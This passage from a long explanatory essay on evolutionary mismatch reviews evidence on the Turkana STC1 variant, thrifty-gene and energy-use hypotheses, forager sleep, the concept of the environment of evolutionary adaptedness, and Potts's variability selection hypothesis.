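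The other standard example is a variant of *CREBRF* found in Samoans. It shows signs of past selection, and in laboratory cells it reduces energy use and increases fat storage. Samoans who carry it are about 1.3 times as likely to be obese, but their risk of Type II diabetes is 1.6 times lower, so whether the variant is harmful today depends on which disease researchers count. Neel proposed thrifty genes to explain diabetes, and the best candidate for such a gene has the opposite effect to the one he predicted.

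*Adaptations to water stress and pastoralism in the Turkana of northwest Kenya* (Lea, Caldas and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible third case. The researchers sequenced 367 whole genomes, 308 from Turkana and 59 from neighboring groups. When selection spreads a variant quickly, the DNA around it spreads too, leaving long shared stretches and unusual frequency differences between populations. The researchers looked for these signs of selection with three statistics and found eight regions that showed them on all three.

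One region lies near *STC1*, a gene that becomes more active in the kidney during dehydration. The Turkana have good reason to need it, since 89 percent of the 175 people tested were at least mildly dehydrated, and their diet of milk, meat and blood gives the kidneys a lot of waste to remove. The same region shows signs of selection in the Daasanach, who belong to a different lineage but also herd animals in dry country.

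The researchers then simulated many possible histories and trained a neural network to recognize which ones resembled the real data. It estimated that selection began about 348 generations ago, with a selection coefficient *s* of about 0.041. The coefficient is the proportional advantage of one genetic variant over another, per generation. In the simplest model, a variant that makes up a fraction $p_0$ of all copies of a gene spreads according to

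$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + st,$$

where *t* is the number of generations. With *s* = 0.041, a variant would go from 10 percent to 75 percent in about 80 generations, or some 2,000 years. The estimate for *STC1* is close to those for the variants that let adults digest milk, but the researchers warn that it depends on an uncertain population history and an unknown starting frequency. They put the onset of selection within about the last 7,000 years. E1 for this variant is therefore desert herding, and the Pleistocene has nothing to do with it.

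### What the Turkana genomes show about cities

In the last part of the paper, Lea and colleagues suggest that moving to cities sets the Turkana up for evolutionary mismatch. Their evidence is that:

- more than 90 percent of herders regularly consume blood, milk and red meat, against 0, 47 and 31 percent of urban Turkana;
- blood levels of urea and creatinine, two measures related to kidney function, differed between urban people and rural herders in a sample of 447;
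- genes involved in the response to heat and in inflammation were active to different degrees in urban and rural people, in a sample of 230;
- variants near the genes whose activity differed showed more signs of past selection than variants near other genes.

These results show that city life changes the bodily systems on which selection may have acted, but not that any selected variant harms people in cities. The body makes urea when it breaks down protein, so we would expect people who eat less meat to have different urea levels whether or not they were ill.

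In a news item from UC Santa Barbara, the anthropologist Michael Gurven, a co-author of the paper, says that Turkana in towns are at greater risk of hypertension, kidney disease and diabetes. The 2020 study partly supports this, as it found higher blood pressure and glucose in urban Turkana. But it compared lifestyles, not genotypes, and living in a town could raise risk equally whatever variant people carry.

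A proper test would compare carriers and non-carriers in both settings. If the *STC1* variant is mismatched, carriers should be healthier than non-carriers among herders but less healthy in cities. This will be hard to test with current samples because the three variants with the strongest signs of selection have frequencies of 75 to 84 percent among the Turkana, so only about 3 to 6 percent of people would have no copy of a given variant. In a sample of 447, that is about 11 to 28 people, split between urban and rural areas.

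The researchers do not yet know which of the region's variants selection favored. The three leading candidates are nearly universal outside Africa, perhaps by chance, so most of the world's city-dwellers already carry them. This makes the variants unlikely to be a special danger to the Turkana, though they could still be harmful.

### Famine or chance

Neel's thrifty genotype hypothesis is the most famous mismatch explanation of obesity and diabetes. The usual version is that famines killed people who stored little fat, so genes for storing fat became common and now make people fat. *The Evolutionary Misfit* (Amatori, 2025) lists three standard criticisms: the hypothesis simplifies human history, exaggerates how often famines happened and how strongly they selected for fat storage, and overlooks the many genes that affect metabolism.

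The biologist John Speakman has made the best-known case against the thrifty gene hypothesis, the idea that famines selected for genes that promote fat storage. He argues that famines were too rare to drive such selection, and that they mostly killed the very young and the old rather than lean adults. He also argues that if selection for fat storage had been strong for long enough, nearly everyone would now become obese when food is plentiful, yet many people stay thin. In 2016 Speakman and Guosheng Wang looked for signs of selection at 115 genetic variants linked to BMI. They found signs at only nine, and selection had favored leanness at about half of those.

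Speakman proposes instead that predators once kept human ancestors from getting too fat, because fat animals are easier to catch. When weapons, fire and group living reduced that danger, selection against fatness weakened. Mutations that raised the upper limit on body fat could then spread or disappear by chance (genetic drift), which would explain why people vary so much in their tendency to gain weight. The hypothesis is compatible with local exceptions such as the Samoan *CREBRF* variant, but its account of predators in the distant past is no easier to check than Neel's account of famines.

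Speakman's theory contradicts the claim that the tendency to become obese was a generally useful adaptation for our ancestors, but obesity could still be a mismatch. A variant that spread by chance might have done little harm when food was scarce and cause obesity now that food is cheap. Lloyd and colleagues' definition of mismatch allows for such a case.

### Exertion or food

In 2012 Herman Pontzer and colleagues studied 30 adult Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania, and found that they burned about as many calories a day as Westerners, after allowing for body size, despite being far more active. The participants drank water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, and the researchers calculated their energy use from the different rates at which these left the body. The result is evidence against the common assumption that obesity spreads with economic development because people in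 offices burn fewer calories than people who hunt or farm. Pontzer proposes that the body partly compensates for exercise by spending less energy on other things.

Thirty people from one group is a small sample, but in 2025 Amanda McGrosky and colleagues published a comparison of 4,213 adults in 34 populations, from foragers to industrial workers. After adjusting for body size, they found that daily energy use was 6 to 11 percent lower in the more economically developed populations, which accounted for only about a tenth of the extra obesity. Among the populations with diet data, those that ate more ultra-processed food had more body fat. This is a correlation between populations, and estimates of what people eat are notoriously poor, but it suggests that food is the main mismatch involved in obesity.

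Research on the Orang Asli seems to point the other way. In *Physical activity and cardiometabolic health across an extreme lifestyle gradient*, people who took more steps and spent less time inactive had lower weight, less body fat and less diabetes. But excess weight and illness may also make people walk less, and a single round of measurements cannot show which came first.

The case for inactivity as the main cause of obesity is weak, but inactivity may still damage the heart. Lea and colleagues report that people in subsistence populations get 5 to 10 times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrial societies. They also cite research on 661,137 adults in the United States and Europe, in which people about as active as the Hadza and Tsimane had a lower risk of death. Exercise makes arteries more elastic and reduces inflammation, which could explain how it protects the heart.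 Diet and inactivity both remain possible causes of heart disease.

### Sleep

According to a familiar claim, people naturally sleep eight or nine hours, and electric light and screens have shortened their sleep. In 2015 Gandhi Yetish and colleagues measured sleep in three groups living largely without electric light: the Hadza, the San of Namibia and the Tsimane. They recorded 94 adults over 1,165 days with wrist devices that infer sleep from movement. The groups averaged between 5.7 and 7.1 hours of sleep a night, and people usually fell asleep about three hours after sunset.

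David Samson and Leela McKinnon pooled studies of industrial and small-scale societies in 2025 and reached a similar conclusion. People in industrial societies slept longer and were awake for less of their time in bed. The claim that modern life has shortened sleep therefore fails, because the supposed harm is not more common in the novel environment.

This does not mean that six hours is ideal, because a trait can work better in a new environment than in the old one. Foragers may sleep less because they are cold, uncomfortable or listening for danger, and people with a mattress and a locked door may be better off.

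Two narrower claims about sleep may still be true. Few people in Yetish's groups complained of insomnia, which is common in industrial countries. Samson and McKinnon found that people in industrial societies have weaker daily rhythms of rest and activity. Dim indoor light by day and bright light in the evening are a plausible cause, but these comparisons do not show that the weaker rhythm makes people ill.

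### Which claims passed, failed or were narrowed

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Industrial life causes a heart disease unknown to our ancestors | Narrowed: the disease is old, but it now starts much earlier and affects more people |
| Moving from herding to town life worsens heart and metabolic health | Passed for risk markers; the responsible feature of town life is unknown |
| A rural childhood makes later city life more harmful | Failed among the Turkana |
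| *APOL1* variants are mismatched in the United States | Passed if losing a benefit is enough; doubtful if the harm must be new |
| The *CREBRF* variant is mismatched | Narrowed: it raises the risk of obesity and lowers the risk of diabetes |
| The selected *STC1* variant harms urban Turkana | Untested |
| Famines made genes for obesity common in humans | Failed as a general explanation |
| People become obese mainly because they burn fewer calories | Failed: lower energy use explains about a tenth of the difference |
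| Modern people sleep less than their ancestors did | Failed as far as living small-scale societies can show |

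## Whether there was one ancestral environment

The ancestral environment (E1) of the Turkana variants near *STC1* is a desert where people have herded animals for a few thousand years. If humans and rhesus monkeys share a readiness to fear snakes by common descent, the E1 of that readiness dates back to before the ancestors of monkeys and apes separated. Popular accounts of mismatch usually give every human trait the same E1, an African savanna where small bands hunted and gathered until farming began. Critics are right that no such single environment existed, but many mismatch claims do not depend on there having been one.

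### What the EEA is

Bourrat and Griffiths trace the idea of a cave man ill-suited to the modern city back to 1922, when a writer used it to explain poor mental health. John Bowlby used the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" (EEA) in his 1969 book on infants' attachment to their mothers. He proposed that infants cry and cling because this kept them safe from predators in the past, and he was fairly sure that no civilized people live in anything like the setting in which such behavior evolved. According to *Sense and Nonsense* (Laland 2002), evolutionary psychologists who took up the term generally used it to mean the Pleistocene world of Stone Age hunter-gatherers.

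John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whose work gave rise to the best-known school of evolutionary psychology, rejected the idea of a single ancestral environment. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they wrote that the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) "is not a place or a habitat, or even ...". They defined it as a statistical composite of the features of past environments that affected a given adaptation, weighted by how often ancestors met them and how much they mattered for fitness. Each adaptation therefore has its own EEA, so the EEA of the eye differs from that of language. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, adds that two primate species can evolve side by side in the same trees and still have different EEAs, because they use different features of those trees.

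Tooby and Cosmides call the regularities that make up the composite *invariances*. Some are simple, such as a temperature that always stayed above freezing. Others are a mean with a standard deviation, or a complex conditional, such as shrikes being more likely to catch kangaroo rats under a full moon at one time of year.

Tooby and Cosmides's clearest example comes from the Israeli kibbutz, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy and had little sexual interest in one another as adults. They attribute this to the Westermarck mechanism, which dampens sexual interest in people with whom one spent early childhood. The mechanism prevented inbreeding in the past, when those people were mostly close kin, but in the kibbutz it ruled out suitable partners. This argument requires that children who grew up in close contact in the past were usually related, but it does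 not matter whether they lived in forest or on grassland.

Tooby and Cosmides still used "Pleistocene" as shorthand for the human EEA, because they thought its time depth suited nearly all human adaptations, with adult milk digestion among the few exceptions. They also coined the slogan "our modern skulls house a Stone Age mind", which has probably reached more readers than their definition, and people who know only the slogan will naturally picture a place.

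### Many habitats and many populations

The climate of the Pleistocene varied enormously, and some defenders of the EEA replied that social life was what stayed the same. *EEA = Invariances* (2012) includes a critic's complaint that this reply is a way "to salvage the idea". Researchers can at least check whether social life stayed the same, and the anthropologist Robert Foley's work suggests that it changed too.

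In *The adaptive legacy of human evolution*, Foley (1995) called for accounts of the EEA to rest on sound evidence about extinct human relatives and their environments. *An Evolutionary and Chronological Framework for Human Social Behaviour* (Foley, 1996) offers a tentative chronology based on fossils, archaeology and comparisons among living primates. On his dates, living in stable social groups is at least 35 million years old. Communities built around related males go back 5 to 8 million years, and slow growth with a long childhood goes back about 300,000 years. Small, flexible bands that share food and divide work by sex appeared last, with modern humans, which would make them about 100,000 years old in Africa, 35,000 in Europe and less than 20,000 in the Americas. Foley concludes that the EEA is "by no means unitary", and that settled farming may be a significant part of the human heritage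 rather than just a recent aberration.

Tooby and Cosmides define the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) as a composite of selection pressures, which includes predators and hunger as well as food and company. This does not imply that the EEA was the optimal environment for humans, as Foley takes it to be. But he is right that many researchers in practice equated the EEA with hunting and gathering, and his chronology is a good reason to follow Tooby and Cosmides' definition instead and date each trait separately.

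Even within one period there was more than one population. In 2018 the archaeologist Eleanor Scerri and colleagues argued that *Homo sapiens* emerged from groups scattered across Africa rather than in a single region. They proposed that deserts and forests separated these groups for long periods, and that the groups mixed when conditions allowed. They cited early fossils from Morocco, Ethiopia and South Africa, which combine modern and older features in different ways, and regional differences in stone tools.

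If ancestral human groups lived in very different habitats, no single landscape can represent E1, the ancestral environment. But this diversity would strengthen some mismatch claims. A trait found in all living people must either have spread from one group to the rest or have been useful to groups in very different habitats. A feature that all those habitats shared is a better candidate for an invariance than one known only from the savanna.

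In 1998 the anthropologist William Irons proposed replacing the EEA with the "adaptively relevant environment", meaning the environmental features with which an adaptation must interact to raise fitness. A farming village may then be novel for one trait and familiar for another, since its cereals are new to the gut but its infants depend on their mothers as much as foragers' infants do. Tooby and Cosmides had already said something close to this, but Irons's term is harder to mistake for a place.

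### An average in which nobody lived

Griffiths and Bourrat reply to the critics that researchers in evolutionary medicine normally treat the EEA as a set of parameters in a model of natural selection. The parameter values are a weighted sum of the environments a population experienced while a trait evolved. For example, researchers studying adaptation to high altitude work out how long people lived at each altitude, and the EEA summarizes that record.

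The result can be a world that no ancestor inhabited. Suppose a lineage spends 60 percent of its generations in lowlands at 28°C and 40 percent in highlands at 12°C. Its weighted mean temperature is

$$0.6 \times 28 + 0.4 \times 12 = 21.6,$$

and nobody in the lineage ever lived at 21.6°C.

The number still means something. Suppose each body has an inherited temperature setting *z* that it can't adjust, and that fitness at temperature *T* is

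$$w(T) = 1 - 0.001\,(T - z)^2.$$

The best long-run setting is close to 21.6. It reduces fitness by about 4.1 percent in lowlanders and 9.2 percent in highlanders, an average of 6.1 percent over the lineage's history.

If their descendants move to a city at 30°C, they lose 7.1 percent of their fitness. This is a slight mismatch compared with the average loss in the past, but an improvement compared with the loss in the highlands. The right baseline is fitness averaged over the ancestral habitats, which is how Bourrat and Griffiths define expected fitness. A researcher who instead used fitness in the average habitat, at 21.6°C, where the loss would be zero, would make the mismatch look seven times as large as it is. Descendants who moved to a place at 21.6°C would do better than any of their ancestors, although the climate would be new to them.

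Tooby and Cosmides' definition weights each habitat by its effect on fitness as well as its frequency. If a poor fit reduced fitness three times as much in the highlands as in the lowlands, the best setting would fall to about 17°C, even though the lineage spent most of its time somewhere warm. To use the composite properly, researchers therefore need to know both how long people lived in each habitat and how it affected their fitness.

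The average also leaves out movement between habitats. People who could adjust a trait to each habitat would do better than people with any fixed version of it, so selection might favor flexibility. Some researchers think the unstable Pleistocene climate had this effect. The definition of the ancestral environment allows for this, since it can include regularities that hold only under certain conditions, but a researcher who records only the average will miss them.

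### Whether anyone can fill in the parameters

Even a sound definition of the ancestral environment is of little use if nobody can find the values it requires, as the philosopher David Buller argued in his 2005 book *Adapting Minds* and summarized in Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind*. According to Buller, if evolutionary psychologists describe an ancestral problem broadly, such as getting a mate, they learn almost nothing about the mind, because every sexual species has that problem. Male bowerbirds solve it by building decorated bowers, and male hangingflies by offering captured prey. If the psychologists describe the problem precisely enough to be informative, he argues, they are guessing, because fossils and tools reveal very little about social life.

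Buller adds a point from Richard Lewontin. Woodpeckers and thrushes can live around the same tree, but bark matters to the woodpecker, while the stones on the ground matter to the thrush, which breaks snail shells on them. To know which parts of the past posed problems for human minds, we would therefore already have to know what those minds were like. Symons makes the same point with his two primates in the same trees, but he treats it as part of what an EEA is, whereas Buller treats it as a reason we can't discover the EEA of a mental trait.

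Tooby and Cosmides reply that ignorance of the past does not justify substituting present conditions for it, and that the present is full of evidence about the past because past causes produced it. The first point is correct. The second holds when the evidence is independent of the trait under study. For example, records of where people lived can show how long a population has been at high altitude without relying on facts about its blood. But if the only evidence that ancestral people faced a certain social problem is that people today have a mental mechanism that would solve it, the argument is circular, and Maung's worry about assumed ancient minds applies.

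Buller also argues against the claim that we have Stone Age minds, because some parts of the mind are older than that and others are newer. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp traces systems for fear and rage back to before the first mammals, and selection continued after farming began. This is evidence against a single Pleistocene EEA, but not against a separate EEA for each trait.

Griffiths and Bourrat accept part of Buller's complaint. They agree that some writers, including those who introduced the term "mismatch" in 1988, treated the EEA as a specific set of environmental factors. They also say that our ability to determine the parameters limits how rigorous mismatch explanations can be. That limit is much more severe for some claims than for others.

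### How much of the past a claim requires

Cofnas (2016) observes that people speak of mismatch when an environment deviates from the ancestral one "in some essential-but-not-yet-defined way". Under Symons's workable test, an environment is novel if at least one feature to which the species is adapted now lies outside its long-term range. Applying this test requires knowing the limits of that range, which are often easier to establish than an average.

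Gravity is the simplest case because it was the same in every ancestral habitat. It has not changed since, so it supports no mismatch claim about people on Earth. Astronauts lose bone and muscle in orbit, but explaining this does not require knowing where their ancestors lived.

Griffiths and Bourrat consider gut parasites a relatively unproblematic example of mismatch. Worms were a more or less constant part of human life, and the developed world has almost eliminated them within recorded history. Parasite loads presumably differed between wet and dry country, but that matters little if the change is from some worms to none. Some researchers propose that the loss of worms causes allergies, but that is a separate question, which reconstructing the past will not settle.

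Short-sightedness is a similar case. Lloyd and colleagues discuss a mismatch explanation based on the distances over which eyes focus. Children once grew up outdoors in both forest and grassland, so this explanation doesn't depend on which habitat humans evolved in. But rooms are also much dimmer than daylight, so focusing distance and light level changed together, and evolutionary history alone can't show which change harms the eye.

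The supply of sugar varied with season and place, and any figure for the ancestral average would be a guess. But the usual mismatch claim depends only on an upper limit, which is that no forager could get cheap, refined sugar every day of the year.

More exact claims about diet need more. Bourrat and Griffiths describe the "protein leverage" hypothesis, on which people keep eating until they have had a fixed amount of protein. If protein falls from 14 to 12.5 percent of the calories in their food, they have to eat about 14 percent more fat and carbohydrate to reach the same amount:

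$$\frac{0.875/0.125}{0.86/0.14} \approx 1.14.$$

The rule would have done little harm when low-protein foods were rare, and it would make people fat now that such foods are everywhere. But ripe fruit and honey are also low in protein, so the hypothesis depends on how much of the ancestral diet they supplied and for how many months, which must have differed between habitats. Bourrat and Griffiths use the hypothesis only to illustrate how a mismatch might work.

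Group size varied more than popular accounts suggest. Foley reconstructs small foraging parties inside larger communities, which split when they grew too big. A claim that humans have one natural group size therefore has to specify which group and when, but the claim that no Pleistocene human lived among a million people doesn't, because it only sets an upper limit. Symons's proposal about beauty also relies on an upper limit, in this case on the range of faces an ancestor saw. He suggests that people learn what an attractive face is by averaging the faces they see, and asks what happens when they see a much wider range than any ancestor did. He calls the idea rough and preliminary.

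Contact with strangers is the hardest of these cases. City-dwellers pass more strangers in a day than a forager would have met in years, but the effect depends on how strangers affected fitness in the past. In Foley's reconstruction, communities of related men were hostile to their neighbors, while women left home at maturity to join other communities. If he is right, an unfamiliar man was often an enemy, but many women spent their adult lives among people who had once been strangers to them, so a single selection pressure does not cover both situations. The claim that people evolved to distrust strangers and therefore find cities stressful depends on the kind of social detail that Buller says is missing.

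John Price's account of depression needs the same kind of detail, since it assumes that small hierarchical groups lasted long enough to shape the mind. Yong and colleagues' hypothesis about status needs less, at least in part. Our ancestors could see signs of success only in the limited number of people they could meet, so today's exposure is beyond any ancestral range. It is less clear whether today's rivalry is too. In Foley's account, ancestral male kin formed coalitions that competed with other groups for territory, and nobody knows how intense competition could get.

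## Variability selection and the unstable Pleistocene climate

In 1996 the paleoanthropologist Richard Potts proposed that the most distinctive human traits evolved because our ancestors' environments kept changing, a process he called *variability selection*. An average of past habitats leaves out how often they changed. If Potts is right, humans may cope well with many conditions that no ancestor met, and novelty alone is weak evidence that modern life harms us.

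### How the hypothesis works

Potts (1998), in *Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution*, contrasts his idea with two older ways of explaining how hominins (humans and their extinct upright-walking relatives) evolved. Habitat-specific explanations credit one type of habitat, such as dry savanna, woodland or ice-age cold. Seasonal explanations credit changes that an individual meets within its lifetime, such as rainy and dry seasons. Both assume directional selection, in which the same traits do well generation after generation. Variability selection works differently:

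1. Over tens or hundreds of thousands of years, shifts in climate and upheavals of the land repeatedly remake the landscape in which a lineage lives.
2. Traits that suit one habitat spread while it lasts and become a handicap when it disappears.
3. Variants that cope tolerably with many conditions lose ground to specialists in stable periods but survive the changes better.
4. After many reversals, genes that build versatile bodies and behavior accumulate. Their carriers can then cope with some conditions that are new to the lineage.

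None of this requires selection to anticipate the future, since versatility spreads because it was useful during earlier changes. The third step is the hardest to accept because it requires types that are worse at competing now to win in the long run. Potts and Faith (2015), in *Alternating high and low climate variability*, call it a controversial part of the model.

### The arithmetic of changing environments

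Suppose that wet and dry generations alternate. A wet specialist has fitness 1.4 in wet generations and 0.6 in dry ones. Its average fitness is 1.0, so it might seem to hold its numbers. But growth multiplies from one generation to the next, and after one wet and one dry generation the type has only 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 of its original numbers. Its long-run growth per generation is the geometric mean,

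$$\sqrt{1.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.92.$$

A generalist with fitness 0.98 in every generation has a lower arithmetic mean fitness than the specialist. But if the two types start in equal numbers, generalists outnumber specialists by about 800 to one after 100 generations.

Another way to survive is *bet-hedging*, in which a parent produces varied offspring without needing any information about the weather. If half of them suit wet conditions and half suit dry ones, average fitness is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.0 in every generation, wet or dry, even though half the offspring always do badly.

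A plastic type does use information. Each individual develops the form that suits the conditions it perceives, pays a cost of 0.05 for the necessary machinery, and reads the conditions correctly with probability *q*. If individuals err independently of one another, average fitness in every generation is

$$1.4q + 0.6(1-q) - 0.05 = 0.55 + 0.8q.$$

The plastic type beats the generalist once *q* exceeds about 0.54 and the bet-hedger once *q* exceeds about 0.56, so it has to do only a little better than chance.

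| Type | Wet generation | Dry generation | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet specialist | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Generalist | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Bet-hedger | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plastic type, *q* = 0.7 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The assumption that errors are independent matters a great deal, because plasticity is much less valuable when a whole population can err at once. If a freak storm or another misleading cue fooled everyone, the plastic type would have fitness 1.35 in some generations and 0.55 in others, and would beat the generalist only if *q* exceeded 0.64.

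In a Smithsonian Magazine *Q and A*, Potts says that "survival of the fittest" makes no sense when the meaning of "fittest" keeps changing, and that he prefers "survival of the versatile". The example shows that he can keep the older phrase, because the fittest type over a changing sequence of environments is the one with the highest long-run growth.

### What the records show

There is strong evidence that the climate swings were large. Foraminifera, tiny sea creatures, build their shells with oxygen from seawater, and the ratio of heavy to light oxygen in the shells rises when the sea cools and ice sheets grow. Potts reports that this ratio varied by 0.3 to 0.8 parts per thousand within each million-year span until five or six million years ago, when the range began to widen. In the last 700,000 years, single swings lasting about 100,000 years covered 1.5 parts per thousand or more, which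 is larger than the total change in the average over the past six million years, as the world became colder and drier.

Shells on the sea floor record changes in oceans and ice, but conditions on land may have changed differently, so sediments from places where hominins lived are better evidence of the conditions they faced. At Olorgesailie, a basin in southern Kenya rich in stone tools, Potts counted 16 major changes in lakes, rivers and terrain between 992,000 and 493,000 years ago, or one every 31,000 years on average.

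Even this does not prove that selection changed direction, because a species can avoid the change by moving with its preferred habitat. Potts raises this difficulty and answers it with places where hominins stayed put. Neanderthals left tools in the French rock shelter of Combe Grenal through nearly the whole period from 140,000 to 50,000 years ago, as the surroundings alternated between woodland and almost treeless steppe. They hunted mainly red deer for some 40,000 years while the tree cover rose and fell, then switched slowly to reindeer when severe cold set in. Yet their limbs and faces seem specifically adapted to cold. They combined flexible behavior with specialized anatomy, so a single lineage can have some traits that help it cope with change and others that leave it vulnerable.

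Potts and Faith asked whether the main events of hominin evolution happened in periods of unstable climate. They predicted those periods from astronomy, so that the fossils could not influence the choice. A wobble of the Earth's axis strengthens and weakens the African monsoon about every 20,000 years, and its effect is larger when the Earth's orbit is more elongated. From this they calculated 32 stages of high climate variability in East Africa over five million years. The variability of dust blown into the Arabian Sea rose or fell as predicted at 53 of 60 transitions between high and low variability. Dark layers in the sea floor of the eastern Mediterranean, which form when the Nile floods strongly, matched the prediction at 37 of 59.

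The researchers focused on the eight longest unstable stages, which each lasted at least 192,000 years and together covered 42.7 percent of the period. They shuffled the dates of the evolutionary events 5,000 times to see how many would fall in these stages by chance.

| Events | Number in the eight long unstable stages | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|
| First known fossils of hominin species in East Africa | 8 of 9 | 2.4% |
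| Last known fossils of those species | 4 of 7 | 69.2% |
| New stone-tool traditions and migrations out of Africa | 6 of 7 | 4.1% |

Better preservation of fossils in unstable periods does not explain the result. At Hadar in Ethiopia, only 24 of 114 specimens of *Australopithecus afarensis*, Lucy's species, come from the long unstable stage, though it covers more than half the time recorded there. But neither of the two low probabilities is below 1.7 percent, the threshold under the strictest usual correction for running three tests. The rest of the timeline also includes the 24 shorter unstable stages, so the test compares long unstable periods with everything else rather than with stable periods alone.

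Potts and Faith cite other work on whether variability selection could happen. The archaeologist Matt Grove tested its feasibility with simulations. These can show that versatile types would spread under assumed disadvantages and rates of change, but not that hominins faced those conditions. Potts and Faith also cite an experiment in which bacteria that competed poorly at first later prevailed because they had more potential to adapt. This makes the third step of the hypothesis more believable, although the bacteria lived under the same laboratory conditions throughout, so they did not prevail because of a changing environment.

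A drill core near Olorgesailie provides the environmental record closest to the relevant archaeological sites. In *Climate and human evolution*, a Climate.gov interview, Potts says that the core spans a million years and that parts of it preserve individual seasons. In 2020 Potts and colleagues compared the core with archaeological sites about 24 kilometers away, where makers of large handaxes gave way to people with the smaller, more varied tools of the Middle Stone Age. The core suggests that water and vegetation were fairly stable until about 400,000 years ago, and that supplies of fresh water, grass and trees then fluctuated more and more. Both climate and movements of the Earth's crust contributed to these changes.

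Erosion has left a gap in the sediments at the archaeological sites from about 500,000 to 320,000 years ago, which is when the tools changed. So although the core may resolve single seasons, nobody can tell whether the new tools came before or after the fluctuations. The match in timing is equally consistent with variability selection and with new tools that spread for some other reason.

Evidence of versatility itself is better. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Emily Hallett and colleagues used dated archaeological sites across Africa from the last 120,000 years to model the range of climates people lived in. They found that it widened substantially from about 70,000 years ago, as people made more use of forests and deserts. This was before the dispersal about 50,000 years ago that gave people outside Africa most of their ancestry. The study dates the widening but doesn't explain it, and cultural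 learning could have produced it without new genes. The late date is also hard to explain by climate alone, because large climate swings had been going on for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Why matching dates is weak evidence

Tyler Faith, who co-authored the 2015 study, later became more skeptical of this kind of evidence. In *Rethinking the ecological drivers of hominin evolution* (2021), Faith, Du and colleagues argue that researchers cannot use the growing fossil and climate records effectively as long as they infer causes by matching patterns between them.

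The origin of our genus illustrates the problem. The earliest known *Homo* fossil is between 2.80 and 2.75 million years old, and Potts and Faith count it as an event in the long unstable stage that began 2.795 million years ago. But a lineage is usually older than its first known fossil, so *Homo* could easily have originated in the preceding stable stage, which lasted about 110,000 years. Potts and Faith reply that such errors should be random and so should not make events cluster in unstable stages. That is a fair point about the nine species as a group, but with so few species, moving one or two of them to stable stages would weaken the result considerably.

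*Microhabitat Variability in Human Evolution* (2021) points out further uncertainty, since much of the climate evidence comes from lake and ocean cores away from archaeological sites, and the climate and archaeological records often differ in date. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* adds that different African regions changed at different times. A drought in one basin may have coincided with good rains in another, so a lineage living in both would not have faced the same conditions throughout its range.

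A core from Chew Bahir in southern Ethiopia, covering about 620,000 years, suggests a more basic difficulty. *Pleistocene climate variability in eastern Africa influenced hominin evolution* reports long, stable humid episodes, which may have favored hominins, and shorter episodes of drought and rapid fluctuation, which put them under stress. Either kind of episode could plausibly have caused evolutionary change. But if researchers can attribute an innovation to either one, almost any date will fit, and the explanation starts to resemble the flexible stories that Gould and Lewontin criticized.

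### Other mammals and slow cycles

Antelopes, baboons and elephants lived through the same climate swings without taking up stone tools. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, argue that a cause outside the lineage should push species living side by side in the same direction. If only one of them changes in a certain way, the explanation has to involve something particular to that species. They favor a rival hypothesis, that hunters gradually ran out of large prey, but this argument doesn't depend on it.

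Studies of other animals offer little support for variability selection. climatechange.ie's *Climatic variability might not drive evolutionary change as much as previously thought* reports a study of African mammal fossils and climate over 3.5 million years, in which major evolutionary upheavals did not follow periods of erratic climate. According to *Environmental variability supports chimpanzee behavioural diversity*, one study found that primates in more variable climates innovate more, but a replication with more species did not find this pattern.

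Potts can reply that his hypothesis predicts versatility, and that versatile species may survive a change without any upheaval in the fossil record. The hypothesis also allows a lineage's existing traits to shape its response, so an ape with free hands and a long childhood could respond to uncertainty in ways that an antelope couldn't. But if those traits mattered, unstable climate was at most one cause, and the hypothesis does not by itself explain why humans are unusual.

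The slow pace of real environmental change is a more serious problem. In the worked example, conditions change every generation, but at Olorgesailie a landscape lasted 31,000 years on average, or about 1,200 generations of 25 years. If the example's wet conditions lasted that long, a plastic type that never made a mistake would have a fitness of 1.35, compared with the specialist's 1.40. The specialist would outnumber the plastic type by 1,000 to one within 190 generations, or less than 5,000 years, and the generalist by the same ratio within 20 generations. There might be no flexible individuals left when the dry period arrived.

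These numbers exaggerate the problem, because real differences in fitness are usually smaller. If flexibility reduced fitness less, a few versatile individuals could persist for much longer. They could also survive in one region and spread into another after the local specialists had died out. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* describes a similar process, in which fluctuations over many millennia eliminate whole populations that lack the traits to withstand them. Slow change could coherently favor versatility in this way, but the process requires many local extinctions, and there are too few fossils to count them.

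Fast changes would select for plasticity more directly, since individuals can respond to a drought that happens in their own lifetime. Potts considers seasonal and yearly variation too limited to explain human versatility, and says that change at hominin sites was not both rapid and extreme. His hypothesis therefore relies on changes that were large but mostly too slow for any individual to notice. Slow cycles may have made short-term fluctuations worse, as the unstable episodes at Chew Bahir suggest. If so, much of the selection would come from the short-term variation that Potts plays down.

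### Mismatch resistance

The philosopher Jonathan Egeland connects human versatility to mismatch in *Mismatch Resistance and the Problem of Evolutionary Novelty* (2024). He asks how people can edit DNA and shop for food on a budget when natural selection can adapt a lineage only to conditions its ancestors met. He calls a trait *mismatch resistant* if it is relatively unlikely to become harmful as conditions move away from those in which it evolved, and he suggests that variable environments favor such traits.

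Egeland's clearest example is the immune system. It produces a random variety of antibodies and multiplies the ones that work against an invading parasite, so it can defeat parasites that the lineage has never encountered. He thinks that general reasoning, which can handle many kinds of information, may be resistant in a similar way, but he doesn't claim to have shown this for any particular mental trait. Resistance also doesn't guarantee future success, because a trait is classed as resistant based on its past performance.

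His definitions need some revision. He counts a trait as mismatched, in an absolute sense, if its bearers' fitness was above 1 in the ancestral environment and is below 1 now. He offers this as a supplement to Griffiths and Bourrat's comparison of fitness in two environments, and it avoids counting a trait that is still highly successful but used to be slightly more so. But it also excludes a trait that lowered fitness from 1.3 to 1.1 in a growing population, however much harm the trait did, and it excludes diseases of old age, which are the best-supported human cases of mismatch.

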